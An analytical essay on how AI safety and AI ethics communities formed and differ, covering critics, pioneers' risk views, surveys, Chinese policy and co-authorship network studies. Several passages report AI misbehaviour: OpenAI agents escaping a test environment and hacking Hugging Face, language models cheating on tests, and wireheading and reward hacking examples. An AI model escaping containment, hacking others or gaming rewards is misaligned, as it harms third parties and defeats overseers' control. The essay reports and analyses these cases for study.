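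The movements in the bundle do share people, as the membership of the Extropian mailing list shows, but the bundle omits a good deal. Effective altruism also grew out of concern for the global poor, and Turing and Wiener worried about machines long before there were any Extropians. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh complained in 2023 that the idea leaves out left-wing transhumanists and resembles a conspiracy theory. Taillandier found that even the transhumanists disagreed among themselves. The biggest problem is that the bundle contains both Yudkowsky, who wants an international halt to superintelligence, and people who want to build it as soon as possible. Gebru and Torres would answer, correctly, that both believe such a machine could decide humanity's fate, but people can believe this without sharing an ideology.

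Even a complete history of the ideas behind AI safety would not show that AI is safe. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson were eugenicists who developed some of the basic tools of statistics, and fairness researchers use those tools without adopting their politics. More modestly, the history is a reason to ask who chose the future that AI safety researchers want to protect.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on history. Engineers test a bridge against a specification, such as the weight it must carry. They argue that nobody can write a specification for a system that is supposed to do everything, so nobody can test it properly. Gebru and Torres would rather see developers build systems for defined tasks. Many AI safety researchers would agree with most of this argument.

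Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the two communities deal with each other: confrontation, refusal to engage, polite coexistence and an effort to find shared problems. They think confrontation can expose hidden assumptions, but that accusing a field's founders of bad intent usually hardens both sides. TESCREAL has probably exposed some hidden assumptions and also hardened both sides somewhat.

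### Princeton's separate argument

Arvind Narayanan, who directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, also belongs to the fairness lineage. He wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning with Barocas and Hardt. But he and Sayash Kapoor rank present and gradual harms above AI takeover for a different reason from most of the FAccT community. They argue from the history of technology that AI will spread slowly enough for people to keep control of it.

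Much of *AI as Normal Technology* explains why adoption is slow. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly copied the doctors' diagnoses. Such failures make hospitals careful. Learning in the real world is also slow when mistakes can cause serious harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed two decades because a mistake during testing can kill someone.

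Even popular AI products may change less than their popularity suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey that found 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

They also argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence. The Ezra Klein Show took the title of its 2026 interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, from that idea. Organisations can limit what an intelligent system has access to, as they already do with employees, and can require it to perform well on small tasks before giving it large ones.

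Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. An asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 was a similar case. It was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war is different, because more research would not remove most of the uncertainty. The distinction is useful, but it does not show that a speculative risk deserves little effort. A 2% chance was a good reason to keep watching the asteroid. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to their essay, Scott Alexander also objects to setting such risks aside.

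### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong, wherever the problem starts. If a criminal asks a model for a persuasive email to an accountant, the request looks the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so training the model to refuse would also block honest users. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message.

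The alternative is nonproliferation, which keeps the strongest models in a few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on the same few systems, much as worms once spread easily because so many computers ran Windows. They cautiously recommend releasing models openly, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they say governments should be ready to change course.

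In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted half of this in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He agreed that AI was affecting jobs slowly but thought its dangers in biology and computer security might justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their case on misuse had never rested on slow adoption, since a hacker does not have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. They argue instead that defenders get the same tools, and that restrictions would delay misuse only briefly because freely downloadable models are months behind the best ones.

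This is a reasonable argument against relying on restrictions alone. But a delay of a few months can be valuable if hospitals and power companies use it to repair their systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that short delays could help defenders. They also concede that the US government has been bad at the patient work resilience requires.

### Critics and the progress of 2026

Some critics of *AI as Normal Technology* are also concerned with institutions. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series on AI in education, Watters (2026) objected to calling AI "normal" at all. The worry is understandable, since a school that thinks a technology is normal may stop asking whether to buy it. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, describes the essay more narrowly, as an argument against premature laws on superintelligence that allows for laws on deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental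 damage.

Other critics think AI is already too capable to be compared with electricity. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that anyone who says AI cannot learn a task now has to prove it, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing the task and train AI on the recordings. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about the speed of social change, so they wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough should not lower anyone's confidence in it and a disappointing model should not raise it.

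The speed of adoption is therefore a fairer test, and the evidence is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that AI coding tools became widespread among programmers within one to four years, while medical systems that match doctors in studies often need another three to five years to reach patients. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, but finds no clear effect yet on the whole economy. Adoption may be slow, or the gains may come only after firms have reorganised. The historian Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, thinks people are adopting the technology in such an ordinary way that it is boring.

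Faster change would need AI that removes the obstacles itself, for example by learning each firm's habits on the job. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it can. In *At a glance*, they list their essays for 2026, including one from June arguing that AI will not replace software engineers and one from August reporting, from two case studies, that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. METR's report on the speed-up inside Anthropic came three months later. It does not contradict the August essay, since AI can speed up research without doing all of it, but it suggests that the limits described in the essay may not last.

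They have partly addressed this. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said that their position did not depend on the prospects of recursive self-improvement. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues announced a new research organisation, STABL, and listed those prospects among the subjects on which people need evidence.

The incidents of summer 2026 challenge the theory more than any benchmark result does. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that an unreliable system would fail small tests before anyone gave it real power. But the agents that got loose inside OpenAI and hacked other companies did their damage before any customer had approved them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a company using agents on its own network has already deployed them, and that better-defended targets would have kept them out. Both points are fair,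 but even if we accept them, outsiders have fewer chances to intervene than the slow path from laboratory to customer seemed to offer.

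## Do shared teachers or a shared country predict what researchers fear?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun worked together for decades and led the development of deep learning, the method behind current AI, in which networks of simple units learn from examples. Hinton and Bengio think AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun calls the idea science fiction. Their disagreement suggests that researchers don't simply take their fears from their teachers and colleagues.

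### Three pioneers of deep learning

LeCun joined Hinton's Toronto laboratory in 1987, straight after his doctorate. Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Labs in New Jersey a few years later. In 2004, when most of the field had given up on neural networks, Hinton persuaded the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research to fund a small programme on them, and LeCun and Bengio took part. The three men shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes LeCun as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

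Hinton changed his mind in early 2023, though more about when powerful AI would arrive than about whether people could control it. On 1 May that year The New York Times reported that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. In 2015 he had told The New Yorker that human-level AI would not arrive before 2070, and that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. By November 2026 he thought superintelligence was much closer, but he made the same point about control in Toronto, where, Field reports, he compared supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

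Language models had convinced Hinton that digital computers may learn better than brains do. Thousands of copies of one model can each study different material and then pool the changes to their connections, so that every copy knows what all of them have learned. People have to explain things to each other, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about a hundred bits of information, while copies of a model with a trillion connections can share about a trillion bits at a time. This is a good reason to expect AI to know more than any person, but it does not show that AI will be hostile. For that, Hinton relies on the argument that training a system to give answers people like does not ensure that it has the intended goals.

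Hinton's estimates of the risk vary widely. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was not unreasonable, according to 董, in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. In October he told The Guardian that the chance of extinction over the coming decades was 10% to 20%, as DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese column, recounts. Within days, Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted him as putting the chance that AI will destroy us at 1%. The estimates may cover different periods, but that can't easily explain a tenfold gap. When Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, complained that such numbers were unscientific, Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything and wanted people to see that the risk was serious, since nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. That is a reasonable defence of the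 warning, but it also means that the exact figure deserves little weight.

Bengio changed his mind at about the same time. He has said that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, persuaded him over the following months that human-level AI might be years away. In March 2023 he signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. He had heard the arguments long before from David Krueger, who studied at his institute in Montreal and had worried about extinction for years. That Bengio changed his mind after seeing a new system, rather than during his years of contact with Krueger, fits the evidence explanation better than the network one.

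In 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that makes predictions without goals of its own. In a September 2026 blog post, summarised by 董, Bengio warned that AI systems could already plan for days or weeks and had the hacking skills to do serious harm. He also feared that companies were only hiding misalignment, because penalising the cheating they catch selects for systems that cheat without getting caught. That November he told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that society was not ready.

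LeCun has argued for years that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. He thinks evolution gave humans that desire because they are social animals, and that engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. He also thinks language models are a dead end, since they learn mainly from text and don't understand the physical world. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He expects progress to be gradual and thinks that, with proper standards, developing AI will be safer than building jet aircraft.

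The exception for mathematics and software is large, because a system would use those skills to improve itself or break into a network. LeCun's argument about dominance is also incomplete, because Russell's coffee-fetching robot has a reason to resist being switched off even without any desire for power.

Hinton and LeCun even disagree about the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton said such things had been pure fantasy a few years earlier. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the test environment was badly designed. Both could be right. Alignment researchers worry about agents that harm strangers while doing what someone asked, and better engineering might well have contained these. The two men's deeper disagreement is about whether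 engineering will still work on a system far more capable than its engineers.

董 reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and has published with Hinton, also blamed weak containment. Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's doctoral students, left OpenAI in 2024 to start a company to build a safe superintelligence. So Hinton's lineage does not predict fear even among younger researchers. Its members do seem to have inherited methods, confidence in neural networks, and the standing to get news coverage.

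### Hutter, Legg and DeepMind

A second lineage looks more like a case of inherited fear. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, then at the research institute IDSIA in Lugano, Switzerland, described AIXI, the perfect learner that no real computer could run. His doctoral student Shane Legg helped him turn the theory into a definition of intelligence, which they published in 2007. They defined it as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and wrote the score of an agent π as

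Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simpler environments count for more. One that needs a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs a 20-bit program. AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score.

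Someone who thinks about intelligence this way has several reasons to worry. The scale extends far beyond human ability. The reward can be for anything, which fits the orthogonality thesis. And the agent pursues its reward signal, which may differ from what its designers want. Suppose an operator can press a button once a day to give an agent a reward of 1, and good behaviour earns 0.9 a day on average, or 900 over 1,000 days. If the agent has a 95% chance of seizing the button and pressing it every day, and gets nothing if it fails, it can expect 950, so it should try. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

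Legg finished his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong he called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He said the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. By then he had founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

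The theory probably gave Legg's worry its form, but it was not his only influence. He had worked for a New York start-up that wanted to build general AI before he met Hutter. He also knew the Bay Area transhumanists, and he and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, through a 2010 conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Jürgen Schmidhuber helped run IDSIA, where Legg worked on the theory, and developed related theories of ideal agents, but his forecast is more optimistic. He expects superintelligent machines to lose interest in people and move into space, where there are more resources.

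Hutter's later students followed a similar pattern. Jan Leike and Tom Everitt went into AI safety, while Joel Veness and Tor Lattimore became known mostly for work on learning algorithms. As a group, they showed more interest in safety than one would expect from an average laboratory. However, students who already took superintelligence seriously had a good reason to choose Hutter, so selection could easily explain this.

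The theory may also mislead people about real systems. AIXI works out which actions will bring reward and takes them. Past rewards have only strengthened a trained neural network's behaviour, and the network may not represent the reward signal at all. Alex Turner, the researcher who rejected the takeover story, made this objection in 2022. Language models have since cheated on tests quite often to get better scores, so the AIXI picture has some use, but researchers will need experiments to find out how far it applies.

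### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016, when few machine-learning researchers took superintelligence seriously, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) restated the older worries as engineering problems. Most of the team, which included Paul Christiano, worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford or Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They thought that discussing extreme scenarios was unnecessary and could lead to imprecise speculation.

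The main example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is a robot that cleans an office. It might knock over a vase because that is quicker, a harmful side effect. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera, which the paper calls reward hacking. It can't ask a person about every object it throws away, so people need a way to supervise it with limited attention. While trying out new ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

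The older ideas are easy to recognise. The vase illustrates the same problem as the mother in Yudkowsky's burning building, and Amodei and colleagues describe reward hacking as a more general form of wireheading. A short passage on related work credits Bostrom's institute and MIRI. It groups them as a "Futurist Community" whose research was more philosophical and rarely dealt with modern systems. Amodei and colleagues also thank Legg for detailed comments and Toby Ord for discussions.

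"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made the problems respectable partly by showing that obvious solutions fail. To keep a robot from breaking a vase as it crosses a room, a programmer could penalise it for every difference between the room now and the room at the start. But then the robot would also try to stop other people from changing anything. The programmer could instead penalise the robot for having influence, measured by how much its choices determine what happens next. By that measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. The robot might even smash the vase to get rid of the option of breaking it later. Researchers can test all of this in a simulation without taking a position on whether AI could end the world.

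Other researchers took up the restatement. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, calls the paper a landmark and organises its discussion of AI safety around the five problems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also uses them, along with the cleaning robot. In 2017 Leike, Everitt, Legg and others at DeepMind turned several of the problems into small computer games. In one, an agent has to reach its destination without pushing a box into a corner where it can't be retrieved. The same year Christiano, Leike, Legg and Dario Amodei, with others, wrote the paper that introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback to deep learning. People from Yudkowsky's circle, Hutter's lineage and mainstream machine learning could all work on that paper without first agreeing on how dangerous AI was.

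Researchers could accept the problems without sharing the fear. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument about advanced AI with the wrong objective. In that survey, conducted in May and June 2016, 70% said the argument pointed to an at least moderately important problem. But 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable. Problems like the vase and the mop gave them something useful to work on in the meantime. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, has since become much more alarmed, and LeCun calls him "deluded".

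### Forty-four years between Asia and North America

The same survey is the best-known evidence that country matters. Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents from Asia gave a 50% chance of this within 30 years, and those from North America within 74 years. The figure was 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

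The North American estimates were still nearly three times as long as the Asian ones in a regression that allowed for seniority, citations, gender and the wording of the question. Seniority and citations made no clear difference. The survey defined region by where someone took their first degree, so a researcher who studied in Beijing and then worked in California for twenty years counts as Asian. Many of the Asian respondents lived outside Asia.

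The researchers disagreed less about specific jobs. These are the median numbers of years, counting from 2016, until machines could do each job:

| Job | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| All jobs | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

Asian and North American researchers agreed almost exactly about when truck driving would be automated, probably because they had all seen the same self-driving cars. They disagreed widely about when all jobs would be automated, for which they had little evidence. The answers about distant events were also somewhat inconsistent. The Asian group expected machines to do every job about five years before they could do AI research, even though AI research is itself a job. Across the whole sample, people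 asked about "tasks" gave a date 45 years away and people asked about "occupations" gave one 122 years away, a 77-year difference due to wording that was larger than the gap between the two continents.

By 2023 the regional gap in timing had probably shrunk. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers and found that those educated in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than everyone else did. The comparison with 2016 is imperfect because the other group now included Europeans, whose estimates had been shorter than the North Americans' in 2016. The 2016 sample was also small, with only about 260 people answering the main question. ChatGPT may have narrowed the gap, because researchers everywhere could try it in the same few months.

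Expecting AI sooner does not necessarily mean fearing it more. In the 2023 survey, the median chance of AI causing human extinction was 10% among people educated in Asia and 5% among those educated in North America or Europe. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move a median from 5% to 10%. On a separate question about how good or bad human-level AI would be overall, the Asian group was slightly more optimistic. Its median chance of an extremely good outcome was 15%, compared with 10% among those educated in North America, and both groups' median for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. Knowing where someone studied therefore helps predict when they expect powerful AI, but helps very little in predicting how much they fear it.

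### Who publishes research on AI safety

*The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, found about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. American authors contributed to 40% of them, Europeans to 19% and Chinese authors to 12%. Among the most cited tenth, the American share was 58%, and China's 20% exceeded Europe's 15%. Chinese authors have a smaller share of safety research than of AI research as a whole.

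ETO's count does not show that Chinese researchers worry less. It included only articles with an English title or abstract, so it missed work published only in Chinese. Its definition of safety is also broad. Prominent topics include fairness, gender bias, and "data poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. A Chinese engineer who protects a face-recognition system from attack counts as a safety researcher under this definition, even if she has never thought about an AI takeover.

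### How China describes the danger

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese document on "AI *anquan*" can cover misaligned systems, hackers, leaks of personal data and threats to the state. An English translator has to choose between "safety" and "security", and some of the apparent difference between Chinese and Western views comes from that choice.

For years Chinese policy dealt mostly with economic growth and control over information. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 that also called for AI to be safe and controllable. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, such as delivery drivers. The 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values", but also to prevent discrimination. Researchers at FAccT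 would recognize the concerns about workers and discrimination.

Loss of control has since appeared in official Chinese documents too. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI safety framework that lists discrimination, fraud, cyberattacks and help with building weapons. It also warns that AI might one day gather resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The framework thus covers both the concerns of the AI ethics community and a danger close to the one Bostrom described. A second version in 2025 gave more weight to preventing loss of control. This combination suggests that the split between safety and ethics owes something to the history of the two Western communities. It doesn't prove that Chinese officials fear a takeover, because a committee can list every risk without deciding which to prioritise.

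Some Chinese scientists had raised the issue earlier. In 2021 the computer scientists Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen and several colleagues published a paper on technical responses to the risks of human-level AI. Gao had lectured the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on AI in 2018. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued in 2024 that concern about catastrophic risk was spreading from Chinese scientists to policymakers, although it was hard to say how deeply the leadership shared it. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, has documented growing Chinese research on aligning language models. Concordia wants China and the West to cooperate, so it has some reason to emphasise what they agree on.

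Chinese and Western scientists have also signed joint statements. In March 2024, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao were among those who backed a list of red lines after a meeting in Beijing. One was that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Yao, in Beijing, is much closer to Hinton on the question of takeover than LeCun is. Hinton travelled to Shanghai in July 2025 for another meeting in the same series, where participants again called for human control of advanced AI. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

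China has its own sceptics. Zhu Song-Chun, who moved from Los Angeles to Beijing in 2020, has long compared AI that learns from huge datasets to a parrot, which repeats what it hears. He would rather build something like a crow, which can solve a new problem after seeing very little. His complaint is closer to LeCun's than to anything in a Chinese policy document.

### Language, the state, migration and the internet

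Language explains little of what researchers believe, though it affects some measurements, such as ETO's counts, and the meaning of *anquan*. Everyone in the 2016 survey had published in English, yet their forecasts differed by decades. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has also been available in Chinese since 2015. Language probably matters more for informal argument, since a researcher who reads technical English comfortably may not want to follow a 300-comment thread on LessWrong.

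State priorities affect official documents, and they may affect what Chinese scientists say in public. A scientist who wants officials in Beijing to listen has good reason to describe misalignment as a problem of control, which any government can understand. American researchers adapt to their government too. But state influence is a poor explanation for the survey gap, because the survey was confidential and many of the Asian respondents worked abroad. Growing up in a fast-changing economy might make rapid progress seem more normal, though nobody has tested this.

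Migration makes the idea of a national view doubtful. Yao taught at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton before he moved to Beijing in 2004. Several other Chinese scientists who signed the red lines had also studied or worked in the United States, or worked for American companies in China. They may have picked up the worry that way, or the organisers may have invited people they already knew. In either case, their agreement with Hinton is weaker evidence that Chinese scientists in general agree with him. Zhu also had a long career in the United States, but he returned to China with a different opinion.

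Researchers in both countries can download the same papers and models, which may be part of why their timelines moved closer together. Their debates remain largely separate because China blocks many Western sites and Chinese researchers argue mostly on their own platforms. The joint statements came out of meetings where scientists spent several days together in person, as Collins would expect. But people who accept invitations to such meetings usually want an agreement already.

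A better test would survey classmates who took their first degrees in China, before and after some of them moved to the United States, and compare those who moved with those who stayed. If the movers' views shifted towards those of their new colleagues, the likely cause would be contact with those colleagues, whereas a difference that existed before anyone left would probably come from selection. The surveys of 2016 and 2023 recorded where people had studied, but their published results don't separate those who stayed from those who left.

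## How separate are the communities in the publication record?

Several recent studies use co-authorship of scientific papers to examine whether the people who study AI risk form separate communities. Safety and ethics researchers mostly co-author papers within their own group, but the divide is less sharp than the best-known figure suggests. Some supposed signs of the divide would also appear in almost any network of scientists.

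### Six researchers and seven ties

A co-authorship network joins two people if they have written a paper together. Newman built such networks for physics, biomedicine and computer science in *Who is the best connected scientist?*. He reasoned that the ties are real working relationships because most co-authors know each other. Very large projects are an exception, since a physics paper with 1,000 authors creates 499,500 ties, many of them between people who have probably never met.

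Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara study AI safety and have written one paper together. Each pair of coauthors counts as one tie, so they have three. Dev, Eli and Fay have three more from a paper on AI ethics. Cara and Dev then write a paper together, which brings the total to seven. The network's homophily is the share of ties that join people from the same community, here six of seven, or 86%.

Each community's own share is 75%. For safety, three of the four ties involving a safety researcher stay within the community. Both shares are lower than the overall figure because the tie between Cara and Dev counts against each community but only once in the total.

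Cara and Dev are brokers because every route between the two communities runs through them. If Ana wants to meet Fay, she needs an introduction from Cara and then one from Dev. To find brokers in a large network, researchers work out the shortest path between each pair of people and count how many of these paths each person lies on.

A homophily of 86% means little unless we know what chance would produce. Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025), in *Homophily in Complex Networks*, point out that the raw share of ties within groups depends heavily on the groups' sizes. If nine researchers in ten belonged to one community and everyone chose co-authors at random, homophily would be about 82% (0.9² + 0.1²).

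Researchers therefore compare a network with a null model, a randomised version of it. One kind keeps the ties and shuffles the labels. There are 20 ways to label three of the six people "safety" and the other three "ethics", and on average they place 40% of the ties within a group. Only two of them, the real labelling and the same one with the labels swapped, reach 86%. So even a division this sharp would turn up by chance one time in ten in such a small network, though practically never in one with thousands of people.

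Another kind of null model keeps the labels but rewires the network, changing who is joined to whom. *A guide to choosing and implementing reference models for social network analysis* (2020) explains that rewiring breaks any association between people's characteristics and their positions in the network. Researchers usually let each person keep the same number of ties, since someone with 200 co-authors will be central however the rest of the network is arranged. Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues (2016), in *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences*, analysed three datasets with many null models of this kind and found that the choice of model substantially changed their conclusions.

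### Safety and ethics at twelve conferences

Roytburg and Miller applied these measures to 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and the safety and ethics of AI. They began with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then discarded papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. A paper with only safety keywords counts as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. Roytburg and Miller labelled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers combined. They excluded anyone with only one paper, so the author network contains 4,564 people.

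They report a homophily of 83.1% for the whole author network, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The two community figures are enough to work out how they calculated the total. For every 100 ties between the communities, 73.5% implies about 277 ties within safety (277 out of 377), and 68.2% implies about 214 within ethics (214 out of 314). That makes 491 ties out of 591 within a community, or 83.1%. The same calculation reproduces every other total in their table to within a tenth of a percentage point.

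The sum leaves no room for a third group, yet 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51%, are mixed. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have left mixed authors out of the total, except for some whom they probably assigned to one side. Under their definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because the joint paper would be part of both records and make at least one of them mixed. If the total included no mixed authors, homophily would be 100%. Roytburg and Miller have published their code, so somebody could check this.

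Either way, readers can learn very little from the 83.1% figure about people who work on both subjects. These people make up half of the regular authors and are the best evidence that the communities overlap. But one paper with a keyword from each list is enough to put an author in the mixed group, so being in it does not prove that someone takes part in both communities.

If the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors each had the same number of ties and chose their co-authors at random, about 50% of the ties would fall within a community (0.55² + 0.45²). Using the numbers of ties implied by the published shares gives almost the same result. The observed share is 83.1%, and in Roytburg and Miller's tests fewer than one in a hundred randomised networks had homophily that high.

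This comparison also has a problem, because the labels come from the same papers as the ties. Suppose Gia and Hal write two papers together and nothing else, and toss a coin to choose each subject. They will always have the same label, although neither prefers one community to the other. Homophily would therefore be above 50% even in a field without any divide, and shuffling the authors' labels does not correct for this.

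Roytburg and Miller also built a network that joins two papers if they share an author. This is probably the better measure, because each paper is labelled from its own keywords, independently of its ties, and fewer than 10% of the papers are mixed. Homophily in this network is 71.2%, compared with about 52% expected by chance from the ties that the published shares imply. More than half of the ties that involve a safety paper join it to an ethics paper. So researchers specialise, but many have crossed over at least once.

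Roytburg and Miller attribute the lower figure to a small number of "bridge" authors who publish on both sides and so connect whole clusters of papers. That is plausible, although how they label authors could account for much of the difference.

The labels also only roughly indicate what people worry about. The safety keywords include "AI robustness" and "explainability", so the network includes many people whose work has nothing to do with an AI takeover. ETO's count of AI safety articles likewise includes many that are unrelated to takeover.

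### Are the brokers unusual?

Roytburg and Miller argue that the two communities depend on very few people. The 1% of authors with the most ties lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, and the top 5% lie on 88.1%. (Their abstract gives the second figure for papers, but their table gives it for authors.) They also tested what happens when the best-connected authors drop out. The table below gives the share of safety–ethics paths that run through the leading authors:

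| Leading authors | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 100 authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the top 1% of authors still lie on 52.9% of the paths between the two groups. Shuffling keeps every tie, so the same few prolific authors would connect almost any two groups drawn at random from this network. Only about five percentage points of the share found with the real labels are specific to safety and ethics.

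A few people lie on most of the paths in other sciences as well. Newman found that, on average, 64% of a physicist's shortest paths to other physicists run through a single collaborator, and 98% run through the top ten. About 70% of the paths to Newman himself from 44,000 scientists ran through two of his co-authors.

Roytburg and Miller also say that the connections between the communities break down much faster than in the null models once the leading authors are removed, but their table points the other way. After 200 authors are removed, the share of paths through the top 5% falls by 37 points in the real network, 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 points with rewired ties. They also stress that the share for the top 1% drops to zero after 100 removals, but it drops to zero in both null models too. The top 1% is only about 46 people, so probably none of them are left to count.

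The communities are modestly separated. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. Part of that gap is unrelated to the divide, because pairs from the same community average only 19.3%, also below the shuffled figure. Shuffling may give some labels to mixed authors, who could well have more connections than specialists.

Two ethics researchers are less likely to be connected within five steps (15.0%) than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher are. Within seven steps, the share of pairs that are connected is only one percentage point lower for researchers from different communities than for researchers from the same community, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

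### Similar words, different authors

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the language of the two fields and did not look at co-authorship. Their 1,770 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences, FAccT and AIES. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 383 papers from an earlier review and collected another 1,397 from 35 organisations and some individual researchers.

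Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a program to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. They then compared every safety paper with every ethics paper from the same year. The average similarity has risen over time, mainly because safety papers have grown more like the average ethics paper.

Two fields can sound more alike without agreeing more. Suppose an ethics paper from 2018 mentions bias four times, a safety paper mentions rewards four times, and neither has any other important words. Their cosine similarity, the usual measure, is 0 because they have no important words in common. It would be 1 if they used the same words in the same proportions. In 2025 both writers mention their old subjects as often as before, but each also mentions language models four times. The similarity is now 16/32, or 0.5, though neither writer has changed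 their mind. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a program much subtler than a word count, but the same thing could happen with it. They also warn that researchers who write with AI may be making everyone's abstracts sound alike.

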